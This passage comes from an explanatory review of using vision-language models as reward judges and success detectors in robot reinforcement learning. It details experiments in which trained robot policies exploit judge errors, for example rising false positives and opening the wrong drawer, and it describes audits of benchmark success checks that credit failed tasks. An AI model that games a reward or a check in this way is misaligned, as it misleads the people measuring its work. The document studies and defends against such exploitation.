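Chen compared it with other models on 268 attempts by a type of robot in its training data and 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside that data. The figures are balanced accuracies, which give successes and failures equal weight.

| Judge | Main-camera input | Familiar robot | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 frames | 95.2% | 78.2% |
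| The same model before robot training | 10 frames | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 frames | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The first two judges also received the final frame from any extra cameras, so the comparison with the others isn't quite even. Still, no model in the table reached 80% in unfamiliar settings. Robot training improved RoboJev only on the robot it had trained with. Robometer, the visual reward model in the drawer experiment, scored 59.8% in unfamiliar settings using the whole video.

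For training a robot, the false-positive rate matters more than balanced accuracy, which doesn't determine it. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 78.2% might have a false-positive rate of 43.6% if it accepts every success, or zero if it rejects 43.6% of successes. RoboJev probably leans towards rejection in unfamiliar settings, since the success probabilities it gave there were often lower than the actual success rates.

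Chen also found that RoboJev was less accurate when it saw only the final frame. Given a random success and a random failure from the unfamiliar settings, it rated the success higher 89% of the time, but this fell to 78% with the final frame alone. Chen warns that even with ten frames, a brief contact, spill or recovery can go unseen, because the frames of a 30-second video are more than three seconds apart. Long tasks such as stirring and folding also remain difficult. Many of the training labels came from GPT-6 models, so RoboJev may have learned mistakes that those models share.

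A harder test is to have a model compare two similar moments. Sudhakar and colleagues showed models pairs of frames from simulated kitchen tasks and asked which frame was closer to completing the task. Some pairs came from a single successful attempt, a few steps apart. Others came from a success and a failure with the same starting position, where the difference might be a gripper a millimetre out of place. Gemini 3 chose correctly 54.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. A smaller model they trained on the policy's own successes and failures reached 93.6%. When they trained it only on successes, its accuracy on the success–failure pairs was 26% lower.

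The group used the trained model to choose actions, not as a reward. At each decision, the policy proposed many action sequences, the model compared the predicted results of five varied ones, and the robot carried out the one the model chose. This raised the number of successful cup-stacking trials on a real robot from 23 to 32 out of 50, and the average success rate over 18 simulated tasks from 43.6% to 49.5%. But success fell on some simulated tasks, from 69.6% to 56.8% for moving an object from a counter to a stove, and from 88.8% to 75.7% for moving one from a sink to a counter. The simulator rendered the five outcomes in these tests, so inaccurate predictions can't be the reason. The model must have chosen candidates that looked better at the end of a short sequence but led to failure more often, which means that even a search over five candidates was enough to do harm on these tasks.

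### Rising reward without success

A policy trained on a VLM's verdicts can learn to exploit the VLM's mistakes. Gumbsch and colleagues show this in Assemble-Nut, a MetaWorld task in which a simulated arm has to pick up a nut and fit it over a peg. The policy's only reward was the verdict of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight VLM that they hadn't adapted to the task. The VLM received the task description and a video of the attempt, and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

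This is unusually direct evidence of exploitation. No attempt succeeded, so every positive verdict was a false positive, and the rise in reward measures the rise in false positives. The task was possible, since policies that Gumbsch and colleagues trained on the simulator's true success signal peaked at around 60–80% success on the MetaWorld tasks.

The VLM's mistake resembles the one with the toy monkey. In recordings of successful attempts, it returned 1 while the arm was picking up the nut, before the nut was on the peg. In effect, this added an unintended shaping reward for lifting the nut. In the 2017 Lego task, holding the brick earned a quarter of the full reward per step. Here an unfinished attempt could earn as much as a finished one, so the reward gave the policy no incentive to put the nut on the peg.

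Gumbsch and colleagues repaired the judge by rewriting its instruction, without retraining the model. They cut each of three demonstrations off at every time step, which produced many clips of unfinished attempts and a few of finished ones. A second VLM received a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the clips the judge had misjudged, and proposed new wording. If the new wording scored better on the clips, it replaced the old. They repeated this 100 times in each of ten separate searches and used the best instruction found.

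The score was

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted},$$

so avoiding false positives counted a hundred times as much as recognizing successes. For PickPlace-Can, another simulated task, Gumbsch and colleagues published the acceptance rates before and after. The last column follows from the formula, and the bottom row shows an instruction that makes the judge reject everything.

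| Instruction | Finished clips accepted | Unfinished clips accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 26.1% | 0.749 |
| Rewritten | 68.8% | 0% | 1.007 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |

A useless instruction thus scores almost as well as the best one found. Gumbsch and colleagues report that searches rarely recovered after reaching such an instruction, so they ran several searches.

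Rejecting 31% of successes is usually worthwhile if it reduces false positives. If the judge misses successes at random, a policy that succeeds twice as often still receives twice as much reward, so training continues in the right direction with less reward. False positives can change that direction. Missed successes do more harm if they are always of the same kind, because the policy then learns to avoid a good way of doing the task.

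The rewritten instructions mostly spell out what to look for. One describes the nut as a grey circular object, and others list signs of failure or mention small misalignments that the VLM should ignore. Some are wrong, such as one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because that is closer to how the VLM interprets the image. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction fitted so closely to one model and one view could stop working if the camera moved.

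On the MetaWorld tasks, including Assemble-Nut, policies trained with rewritten instructions did better than those trained with any of the other VLM rewards, and success rates rose by up to 40%. When pushing a mug under a coffee machine, they succeeded almost as often as policies trained on the true signal. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction led to a success rate 20% higher than the original instruction did after about 100 episodes, roughly matching the result with a hand-built success criterion.

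The clips were limited because they all came from good demonstrations. They show the unfinished stages of a correct attempt, such as a nut on its way to the peg, but not a dropped nut or an arm blocking the camera. The repair therefore removed false positives that occur during a correct attempt, but a policy that behaves differently could still find others.

### Requiring more confidence

Raising the threshold for success also makes a judge stricter. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a higher threshold in *VLAW* to filter training data. They wanted to improve a robot policy with few real attempts, so they trained a video generator (a world model) to predict what the cameras would show after each action. The policy then practised inside the generated videos, 500 times per task in each round. A VLM selected the attempts it judged successful, and the policy learned to imitate them.

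Guo and colleagues first took the VLM's direct answer to whether the robot had completed the task. On 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand, the results were:

| | VLM accepted | VLM rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 15 | 7 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

The VLM accepted 44% of the failures. The starting policy succeeded in 46% of real trials. If these rates held for the 500 generated attempts, the VLM would select about 157 successes and 120 failures, so 43% of the examples for imitation would be failures.

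They therefore accepted an attempt only if the VLM gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report that this greatly reduced the number of false positives. Assuming that the VLM's direct answer was "yes" whenever "yes" was the more likely word, the seven successes it rejected had "yes" probabilities below 0.5, so the stricter rule would reject them too. That rule must therefore reject at least 7 of the 22 successes, or 32%.

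Such losses matter less in filtering than in an exam. Suppose the threshold reduced acceptance to 50% of successes and 10% of failures. The VLM would then select 115 successes and 27 failures from 500 attempts. That is fewer successes than before, but only 19% of the selected attempts would be failures, and the world model can generate more attempts.

The generated video could also cause false successes, because even a perfect VLM judge would accept a video that wrongly showed the robot succeeding. Guo and colleagues replayed the recorded actions from 50 interactions in the world model and compared the outcomes with what had really happened. When they had adapted the model only with expert demonstrations, it turned 11 of 20 real failures into successes. After they added the policy's own attempts, including its failures, it did so once.

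After two rounds, the policy's average success rate on five real tasks, including stacking blocks and scooping snacks, had risen from 46% to 87%. A policy that imitated only its successful real attempts reached 75%. The filter was evidently good enough for this purpose, but the conditions were favourable. People labelled the real attempts, the group had adapted the VLM to those labels, and two rounds gave the policy little opportunity to drift towards behaviour that the VLM still misjudged.

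The right threshold may also differ between settings. In Chen's tests, the average gap between RoboJev's probabilities and the actual success rates was 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and 15 in unfamiliar settings. A threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't guarantee the same reliability in a new laboratory, and Chen suggests choosing the threshold with locally labelled attempts.

### Grading policies and training them

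Judges with known error rates are already useful when nobody trains on their verdicts. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests robot policies around the clock. Researchers submit a policy, a real arm attempts the task, a success detector judges the final image, and another learned policy puts the objects back. The system completes about 500 attempts a day and needs human help roughly three times a day.

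Zhou and colleagues used a general VLM as the detector and adapted it to each task with about 1,000 images, which took less than ten minutes to collect. It answers questions such as whether the drawer is open. This returns to one classifier per task, although a pre-trained VLM tolerates small changes in the scene better than a classifier trained from scratch on so few images. The automatic results agreed closely with evaluations run by people.

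Some arithmetic shows why a detector can grade policies well despite its errors. Let $q$ be a policy's true success rate, and suppose the detector accepts a share $t$ of successes and $f$ of failures. The measured success rate is then

$$a = qt + (1-q)f.$$

If $t = 0.96$ and $f = 0.04$ for every policy, this becomes $a = 0.04 + 0.92q$. A better policy always gets a higher measured rate, so with enough trials the ranking is right. A researcher who knows $t$ and $f$ can also calculate the true rate from the measured one.

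Training breaks the assumption that $f$ is the same for every policy, as in the earlier mug example. The table adds a hypothetical third policy that has learned to fail in a way the same detector accepts 90% of the time.

| Policy | True success | Failures accepted | Measured success | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, not trained on the detector | 50% | 4% | 50% | 96% |
| B, not trained on the detector | 80% | 4% | 78% | 96% |
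| C, trained on the detector | 20% | 90% | 91% | 27% |

The detector hasn't changed, but its accuracy has dropped from 96% to 27% and it now ranks the worst policy first. A detector's accuracy depends on the set of attempts it judges, and training replaces that set. Submitting many versions of a policy to a system like AutoEval and keeping the one with the highest score would have a similar but weaker effect.

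*RoboReward* provides evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. The paper compares policies trained in three simulated tasks with reward models of varying quality, and finds a strong correlation ($r = 0.83$) between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of the resulting policy. It concludes that a reward model's accuracy on recorded data is a good guide to its usefulness in training.

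This seems a sound way to choose between reward models, since a model that misjudges ordinary attempts will probably be poor at training a policy. But the comparison included an untrained model and several half-trained ones, so some of the correlation reflects the difference between bad models and decent ones. The learning algorithm also limited what the policies could discover. It adjusted only the random noise fed into a fixed policy trained on demonstrations, which probably kept the robot close to familiar movements. An algorithm with more freedom would have more opportunity to find a judge's rare errors.

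The correlation may not extend to new settings either. When Gumbsch and colleagues used *RoboReward*'s larger model as the reward in MetaWorld, the resulting policies solved none of the four tasks, although the same model had ranked first of 22 models on real-robot videos. A person can detect a large rise in false positives by rescoring a few dozen of the trained policy's own attempts, however accurate the judge was on recorded data. At the rates in the table, someone who reviewed 50 failures from each policy would find that the detector had accepted about 45 of policy C's, compared with about two each for policies A and B.

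## Policies that learn to act on the wrong object

Until late 2026, hardly anyone had measured how a learned judge's false positives change while a robot trains on its output. In their September 2026 survey, Wan and colleagues found that developers reported how well their own reward models resisted exploitation, but that no shared benchmark compared them. Every accuracy figure in the survey came from attempts that had not been optimized for a high score. A month later, Luo and colleagues published the *CriticHack* experiments, including the one in which training on Robometer made a robot open the wrong drawer more often as well as the right one.

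### Judges that the policy never trained on

Wan and colleagues turn their proposal to rescore a policy's attempts with judges it never trained on into a single number. A panel of such judges scores the first and last versions of the policy, and so does the judge that gave the reward. If the training judge's average score rises by $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and the panel's by $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$, the share of the gain that the panel confirms is

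$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

Suppose the training judge's average rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and the panel's from 0.30 to 0.40. The ratio of the panel's gain to the training judge's is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so three quarters of the gain appears only in the training judge's scores. A negative ratio means the panel scored the policy lower after training. If the training judge's score barely changes, the ratio can take almost any value, so the survey recommends reporting both differences as well. Researchers can also give the panel only the attempts the training judge accepted and track the share the panel rejects as training continues.

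A judge's published margin of error can't replace this test. Some developers set the margin by conformal prediction. They run the judge on attempts with known outcomes, record the size of each error, and choose a margin that covers, say, 95% of them. The margin should also cover 95% of later errors if the later attempts come from the same pool. Suppose the errors stay within 0.2 except when the robot handles the wrong object, which happens in 5% of attempts. If training raises that share to 25%, a margin of 0.2 covers only 75% of the errors, although the judge hasn't changed. A new margin would be valid only until further training changed the attempts again. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but they guarantee the stated coverage only in the long run.

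### An early count on a real robot

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) mainly introduce a model of that name, but they also count one judge's false positives during training. They fine-tuned an open-weight VLM with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. For each frame, Robometer estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability of success. During training, it also learns to pick which of two videos better follows an instruction, so it can learn from failed attempts that nobody has rated.

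Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task, and others contain a video and a partly reversed copy of it. To teach the model to follow the instruction, Liang and colleagues also pair videos of two different tasks and supply the instruction for only one. The model learns to prefer the video that matches the instruction and to score the other as showing no progress. On new pairs of this kind, it chose the matching video 97.6% of the time.

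In one experiment, a real robot arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. One reward came from Robometer and the other from the smaller of the two *RoboReward* models. The reward model also decided when an episode had succeeded and should end. The policy started at a 20% success rate and trained for about 40 minutes.

| Reward model | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Success rate after training |
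|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |
| *RoboReward*'s smaller model | 6 | 45 | 55% |

Nearly nine in ten of the successes that the *RoboReward* model reported were failures, often because the robot had handled something other than the bowl. Each false positive ended the episode early, so the robot lost practice at the real task. In another experiment, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then cover it with the lid. The *RoboReward* model often gave the maximum score when the corn landed near the pot. The policy trained on those scores often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack, and its success rate stayed at 20%, while the policy trained with Robometer reached 70%.

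The counts show that a judge can accept far more failures than successes while the success rate rises from 20% to 55%. Because they cover all of training, they don't show whether false positives became more common as the policy learned. Robometer had no false positives, so it appeared to solve the problem.

### Success and failure rise together

Luo and colleagues tested Robometer on a harder distinction in their drawer experiment. The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, while the drawer above it was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed this task but pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm. The simulator measured the drawers' positions, while the reward models received only images. This simulator rule measures the instructed outcome fairly directly, though such rules can contain errors.

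The robot used a diffusion policy trained only by imitation. This kind of policy starts with random noise and removes it in steps to produce each short sequence of movements. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of this policy by reinforcement learning, changing only the reward. Some copies received Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of each attempt. The control copies received the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open, as a fraction of 54 mm. Every policy then attempted the task from the same 512 random seeds.

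The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training changed those rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| *RoboReward*'s larger model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

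Three more runs with Robometer and three more with the simulator's measurement gave similar results. Across all eight runs with each reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by at least 7.4 points under Robometer and by at most 4.1 points under the simulator's measurement. If the reward made no difference, the two sets of results would separate this cleanly about twice in 10,000 times.

Even the gain in success looks less impressive because, in about half of the additional successes under Robometer, the robot had pulled out the upper drawer as well as the middle one. Counting only attempts in which the robot left the upper drawer more or less alone, success rose by 4.8 points with Robometer and by 10.8 points with the simulator's measurement.

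In another drawer layout, training with Robometer taught a policy to pull drawers but did little to make it pull the right one. Luo and colleagues started from a policy that had already trained on learned rewards and compared attempts from the same seed before and after the Robometer training. Over five runs, 302 attempts that had previously opened neither drawer far enough to count became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. There was little net movement between successes and wrong-drawer failures, with 45 attempts changing in one direction and 50 in the other.

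The published Robometer recipe used in the bowl experiment didn't prevent this. It subtracts 1 at each step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate collection of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, but only 73% of successes did. The failures also passed it sooner, after an average of 236 steps instead of 295. Because every step lowers the total reward, opening the wrong drawer could therefore yield more reward than opening the right one.

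The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues tested the policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3 arm facing a real cabinet that matched the simulated one. They ran 120 trials of the starting policy and, for each reward, 120 trials divided among three trained policies.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
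| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the arm failed on the wrong drawer more often than it succeeded. These failures were 14.2 points more common with Robometer than with the other reward, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the size of the effect on hardware is uncertain. The direction is much less uncertain, because each of the three Robometer policies had more wrong-drawer failures than any other policy in the comparison, and Luo and colleagues had chosen this measure before the first trial.

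### Why the usual figures looked good

A developer would normally test a reward model by measuring how well it separates successes from failures, often with AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when wrong-drawer failures were the only failures included.

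The overall figure is high because most failures were easy to recognize. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, or 17%. In the other 352, the robot had usually made little progress, and Robometer's AUROC for separating those from successes was 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. In the other drawer layout, it did score wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not. Its AUROC for distinguishing successes from these failures was 0.372 across attempts from before and during training, but its overall AUROC was 0.813.

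The success rate rose, so it didn't reveal the problem either. A reward model could therefore teach a robot to open the wrong drawer and still fit the correlation between accuracy and policy success in *RoboReward*.

A panel of other judges might also miss the problem. If the simulator were the only judge on the panel, the improvement would look mostly genuine, because the true success rate rose by 0.102 during training and Robometer's average score rose by 0.137, a ratio of about 0.74. A panel consisting of *RoboReward*'s larger model would be even less useful, because that model gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score of 0.95.

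The share of accepted attempts that a panel rejects could also look stable while wrong-drawer failures increase. Suppose Robometer accepted every success and every wrong-drawer failure, and nothing else. A panel that could tell the drawers apart would then reject 45% of the accepted attempts before training and 48% after it. The 45% would already be a warning, but measuring the increase in wrong-drawer failures requires counting them as a share of all attempts.

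Luo and colleagues also tested whether Robometer used the name of the drawer at all. They took 3,584 recorded attempts and changed only the instruction. The average scores were:

| Instruction | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Attempts that opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

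Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it scored attempts that opened the middle one even higher than before. *RoboReward*'s larger model also scored these attempts higher, though by a smaller margin.

This is probably compatible with Robometer's 97.6% accuracy on videos of different tasks, because such tasks usually differ in the action or the scene as well as in the object. A model can therefore choose the right video without identifying which of two similar objects the instruction refers to. A bowl among other kitchen objects is also easier to identify than a drawer that differs from others only in its position. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the instructed action on another object in the same scene.

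### Which outcomes become more common

Wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes at the start, yet training made them more common. A formula for an idealized kind of training explains why. Suppose an algorithm maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the best policy produces each rollout $\tau$ with probability

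$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Training therefore reweights what the starting policy already did. The quantity $1/\beta$ is the strength of the reweighting, and a higher strength gives high-scoring rollouts a greater advantage. For a whole class of outcomes $c$, such as wrong-drawer failures, the new share is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

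A rough calculation for the drawer assigns every attempt the average score of its class, $r$, and uses a strength of 2. It then multiplies each class's share by $e^{2r}$ and rescales the three shares to total 100%.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | $e^{2r}$ | Share × $e^{2r}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
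| Other failure | 68.7% | about 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

The real policies ended at about 27%, 25% and 48%. The match is close partly because of the reweighting strength chosen, but any small positive strength makes both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common. With weak reweighting, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds the average over all attempts, here 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures can exceed that average even if they score lower than successes, because the many attempts in which the robot achieves very little pull it down.

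Luo and colleagues did the calculation with each attempt's own score, choosing the strength that reproduced the rise in Robometer's average. The calculation gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, while the eight training runs produced 10.0 and 10.2. The estimate for wrong-drawer failures is too low, perhaps because reweighting can only redistribute existing behaviour and training can also create new behaviour. The training algorithm also limited how far the policy moved in each update and didn't use exactly the penalty in the formula.

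Stronger optimization can produce a different result, because it most favors the outcome with the very highest scores. Luo and colleagues tested this by freezing a diffusion policy and training only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to start from. On the drawer task with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures increased in all five runs. In one run, these failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. The policy in that run came from the layout where Robometer ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, out of nearly 21,000 in that layout.

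A developer watching the success rate would notice this second pattern but not the first. The same formula covers both. Luo and colleagues compared its predictions with the results of 26 selector experiments, which included a stacking task and a reward based on image–text similarity. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. They set the strength to match the rise in reward that each run had reached, so the comparison tests which outcomes gained from a given rise in reward, not how far training would go.

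### The same cubes in different places

The stacking task allowed a test of predictions made in advance. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, half of which stacked the red cube and half the decoy. It mostly chose a cube by position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked.

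Call the two positions A and B. With a decoy that was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave the starting policy's completed stacks these average scores:

| Where the robot picked up the cube | Target on the block | Decoy on the block |
|---|---|---|
| Position A | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Position B | 0.73 | 0.67 |

In either position, the target scored a little higher than the decoy. But position affected the score more than the choice of cube did, so a decoy from B scored higher than a target from A. Since the policy was in effect choosing between positions, Luo and colleagues predicted that training would favour B, whichever cube was there.

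They made this prediction before training, and the results matched it. With the decoy in B, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in three Robometer runs. With the target in B, wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero and the success rate reached 88%. Training on the simulator's record of target success eliminated wrong-object stacks in both arrangements.

A third arrangement kept the decoy in B but made it blue in half of the attempts. Robometer's scores for blue stacks from B averaged only 0.17. The policy's preference for position was about the same with both decoys, so the low scores for blue outweighed the high scores for near-red, and the formula predicted that the policy would favour A. The prediction held again, as wrong-object stacks fell to zero and success rose to 84%.

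These results show how misleading a test in one arrangement could be. The high success rate with the target in B makes Robometer look like an excellent reward, but it doesn't show that the policy learned to identify the target. The final test kept the target in the same position as in training, so a policy that always took the cube from B would have done equally well.

### A check before training

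The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a laboratory can use it to test a reward before training on it. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

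The labels can come from recorded object positions in a simulator, or from a person watching videos of a real robot. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. When Luo and colleagues scored videos of the real arm before reinforcement learning, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59 while all attempts averaged 0.10, so the check would have given a warning there too.

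The check was right for all nine groups of training runs, and for seven of them the prediction came before training. The comparison score below averages over all attempts for drawers and over target stacks for cubes.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | More failures predicted? | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes | 14% → 25% |
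| Drawer, *RoboReward*'s larger model | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Other drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in B | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in B | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in B | about 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 18% → 0% |
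| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no | 20% → 0% |

Nine correct answers are encouraging, but the fourth step requires judgement because the right comparison depends on the task. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace almost any other attempt, so its score should be compared with the average for all attempts. In stacking, the policy chooses between two cubes, so the comparison should be with the average for target stacks. The drawer rule would have raised a false alarm in stacking with the target in B, where the score of 0.52 was above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. The stacking rule would have passed Robometer on the drawer task, because its score of 0.61 was below the average of 0.64 for successes.

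A laboratory with a new task therefore has to work out what its policy is choosing between before it can pick a comparison, and it has to know which kind of failure to look for. The check compares labelled groups of attempts, so it gives no warning of a failure that the starting policy never produces or that nobody has labelled separately.

### Putting the other objects back

Keeping the policy closer to its starting point doesn't fix a reward that fails the check. With Robometer, wrong-drawer failures became more common at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so stopping early only reduces these failures. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" doesn't work either, because Robometer hardly distinguishes the two instructions, and the resulting difference ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

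A task-specific success classifier did work. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 drawer attempts labeled by the simulator and used its output as the reward in the second layout. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-drawer failures fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Multiplying the classifier's output by the score from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, gave no further measurable benefit for this single task with a few hundred labels.

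Their other repair uses Robometer without any labels. After each attempt, the simulator restores the eight moments that Robometer will score, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the images again. The robot and the named object stay as they were. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position and the middle drawer still closed. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

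When three drawer policies were trained on this reward, their success rate rose 14.1 points and their wrong-drawer failures rose only 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement that Robometer had made worse, the repaired reward eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

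Luo and colleagues also trained policies on re-rendered images with every object left in place, to check whether re-rendering alone changed the scores. The wrong-object failures returned on both tasks, and in stacking they made up 47 to 91 of the 128 test attempts. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, success fell from 88 of 512 attempts to 25. Of the 88 original successes, 85 had moved another drawer at least that far, so the rule had withheld reward from nearly every example of the right behaviour.

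The repair requires a list of the objects named in the instruction and a simulator that can move the others, but it doesn't require a rule for success. The repaired reward and a reliable success rule performed about equally well on the drawer, so these experiments give no reason to prefer the repaired reward where such a rule already exists. It should be more useful when there are many tasks and listing the objects for each is easier than defining success.

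Putting objects back also removes evidence of damage. If the arm knocks over a cup on its way to the drawer, the new images show the cup standing, and the robot loses no reward. In these experiments, the upper drawer still opened by more than 20 mm somewhat more often after training, but the increase was no larger than with the simulator's measurement. A task with fragile objects nearby would need a separate check for what the robot disturbed.

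The evidence covers two simulated tasks, only the drawer task was tested on hardware, and each policy had learned just one task. Larger policies that follow many instructions might distinguish objects better at the start, leaving fewer wrong-object failures for training to reinforce. They might also make kinds of mistakes that nobody has labelled. Researchers can still run the check before training a robot in the real world, but they can't re-render its attempts with the upper drawer closed.

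## How often simulated benchmarks credit failed tasks

Luo and colleagues measured Robometer's errors on the drawer task by comparing it with a simulator rule. Most published success rates for robot policies depend on such rules, and in the autumn of 2026 three groups tested them. They found rules that count a task as successful when the gripper is hovering above a bell, a bottle has been knocked off a table, or the robot is still holding a mug. When one group fixed the rules in three benchmarks, most policies' overall success rates changed by less than five percentage points, but one policy's success rate on the bell task fell to zero.

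### Finding the states that a check misjudges

Designers usually test a success check on expert demonstrations. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, evaluates policies only from starting arrangements where a scripted expert passes the check. This confirms that the check accepts one correct way of doing the task. Learned policies also produce attempts that stop halfway or do the task differently, and the expert runs provide little evidence of whether the check scores those correctly.

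Song and colleagues therefore built SimAudit, in which a language-model agent searches for such attempts in four stages:

1. The agent reads the instruction and writes down what must be true when the task is done. Separately, it reads the code and writes down what the check accepts.
2. It compares the two descriptions and proposes states that the check should misjudge.
3. It writes a short program to produce each state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible, and records the verdict.
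4. A second model receives the instruction, pictures of the scene and the verdicts, but not the code, and decides whether the check was wrong.

In one RoboTwin task, the robot must put an object on a stand. The success check requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the latest command to each gripper to be "open". The agent had the robot lift a computer mouse above the stand, then sent the "open" command. The check passed on the next physics step, and the episode ended with the mouse still between the fingers, 21 cm above the stand.

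Song and colleagues count a disagreement as a defect only if the rendered pictures show it clearly, the verdict comes from the benchmark's unmodified code, and the state is physically reachable. A state is reachable if the robot's motions can produce it or if an object comes to rest that way after release. This excludes states in which objects float or overlap because the agent teleported them. Several states that reveal the same flaw in the same task count as one defect.

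The agent proposed 568 states for 142 tasks, and the check gave the predicted verdict for 183 of them. Review and the removal of duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks, about a third of those audited. Two people then examined all 61 and agreed that each was a defect. They also found no valid defects in a random sample of 50 rejected candidates, so the review probably discarded few real ones. The tasks may still have defects that the agent did not propose.

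### Checks that require too little or too much

The audit covered RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 (a set of household tasks), and RoboDojo, which has both simulated and real tasks. Song and colleagues call a wrongly rejected success a "silent failure", the counterpart of a phantom success.

| | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom successes | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 |
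| Silent failures | 11 | 1 | 9 | 21 |

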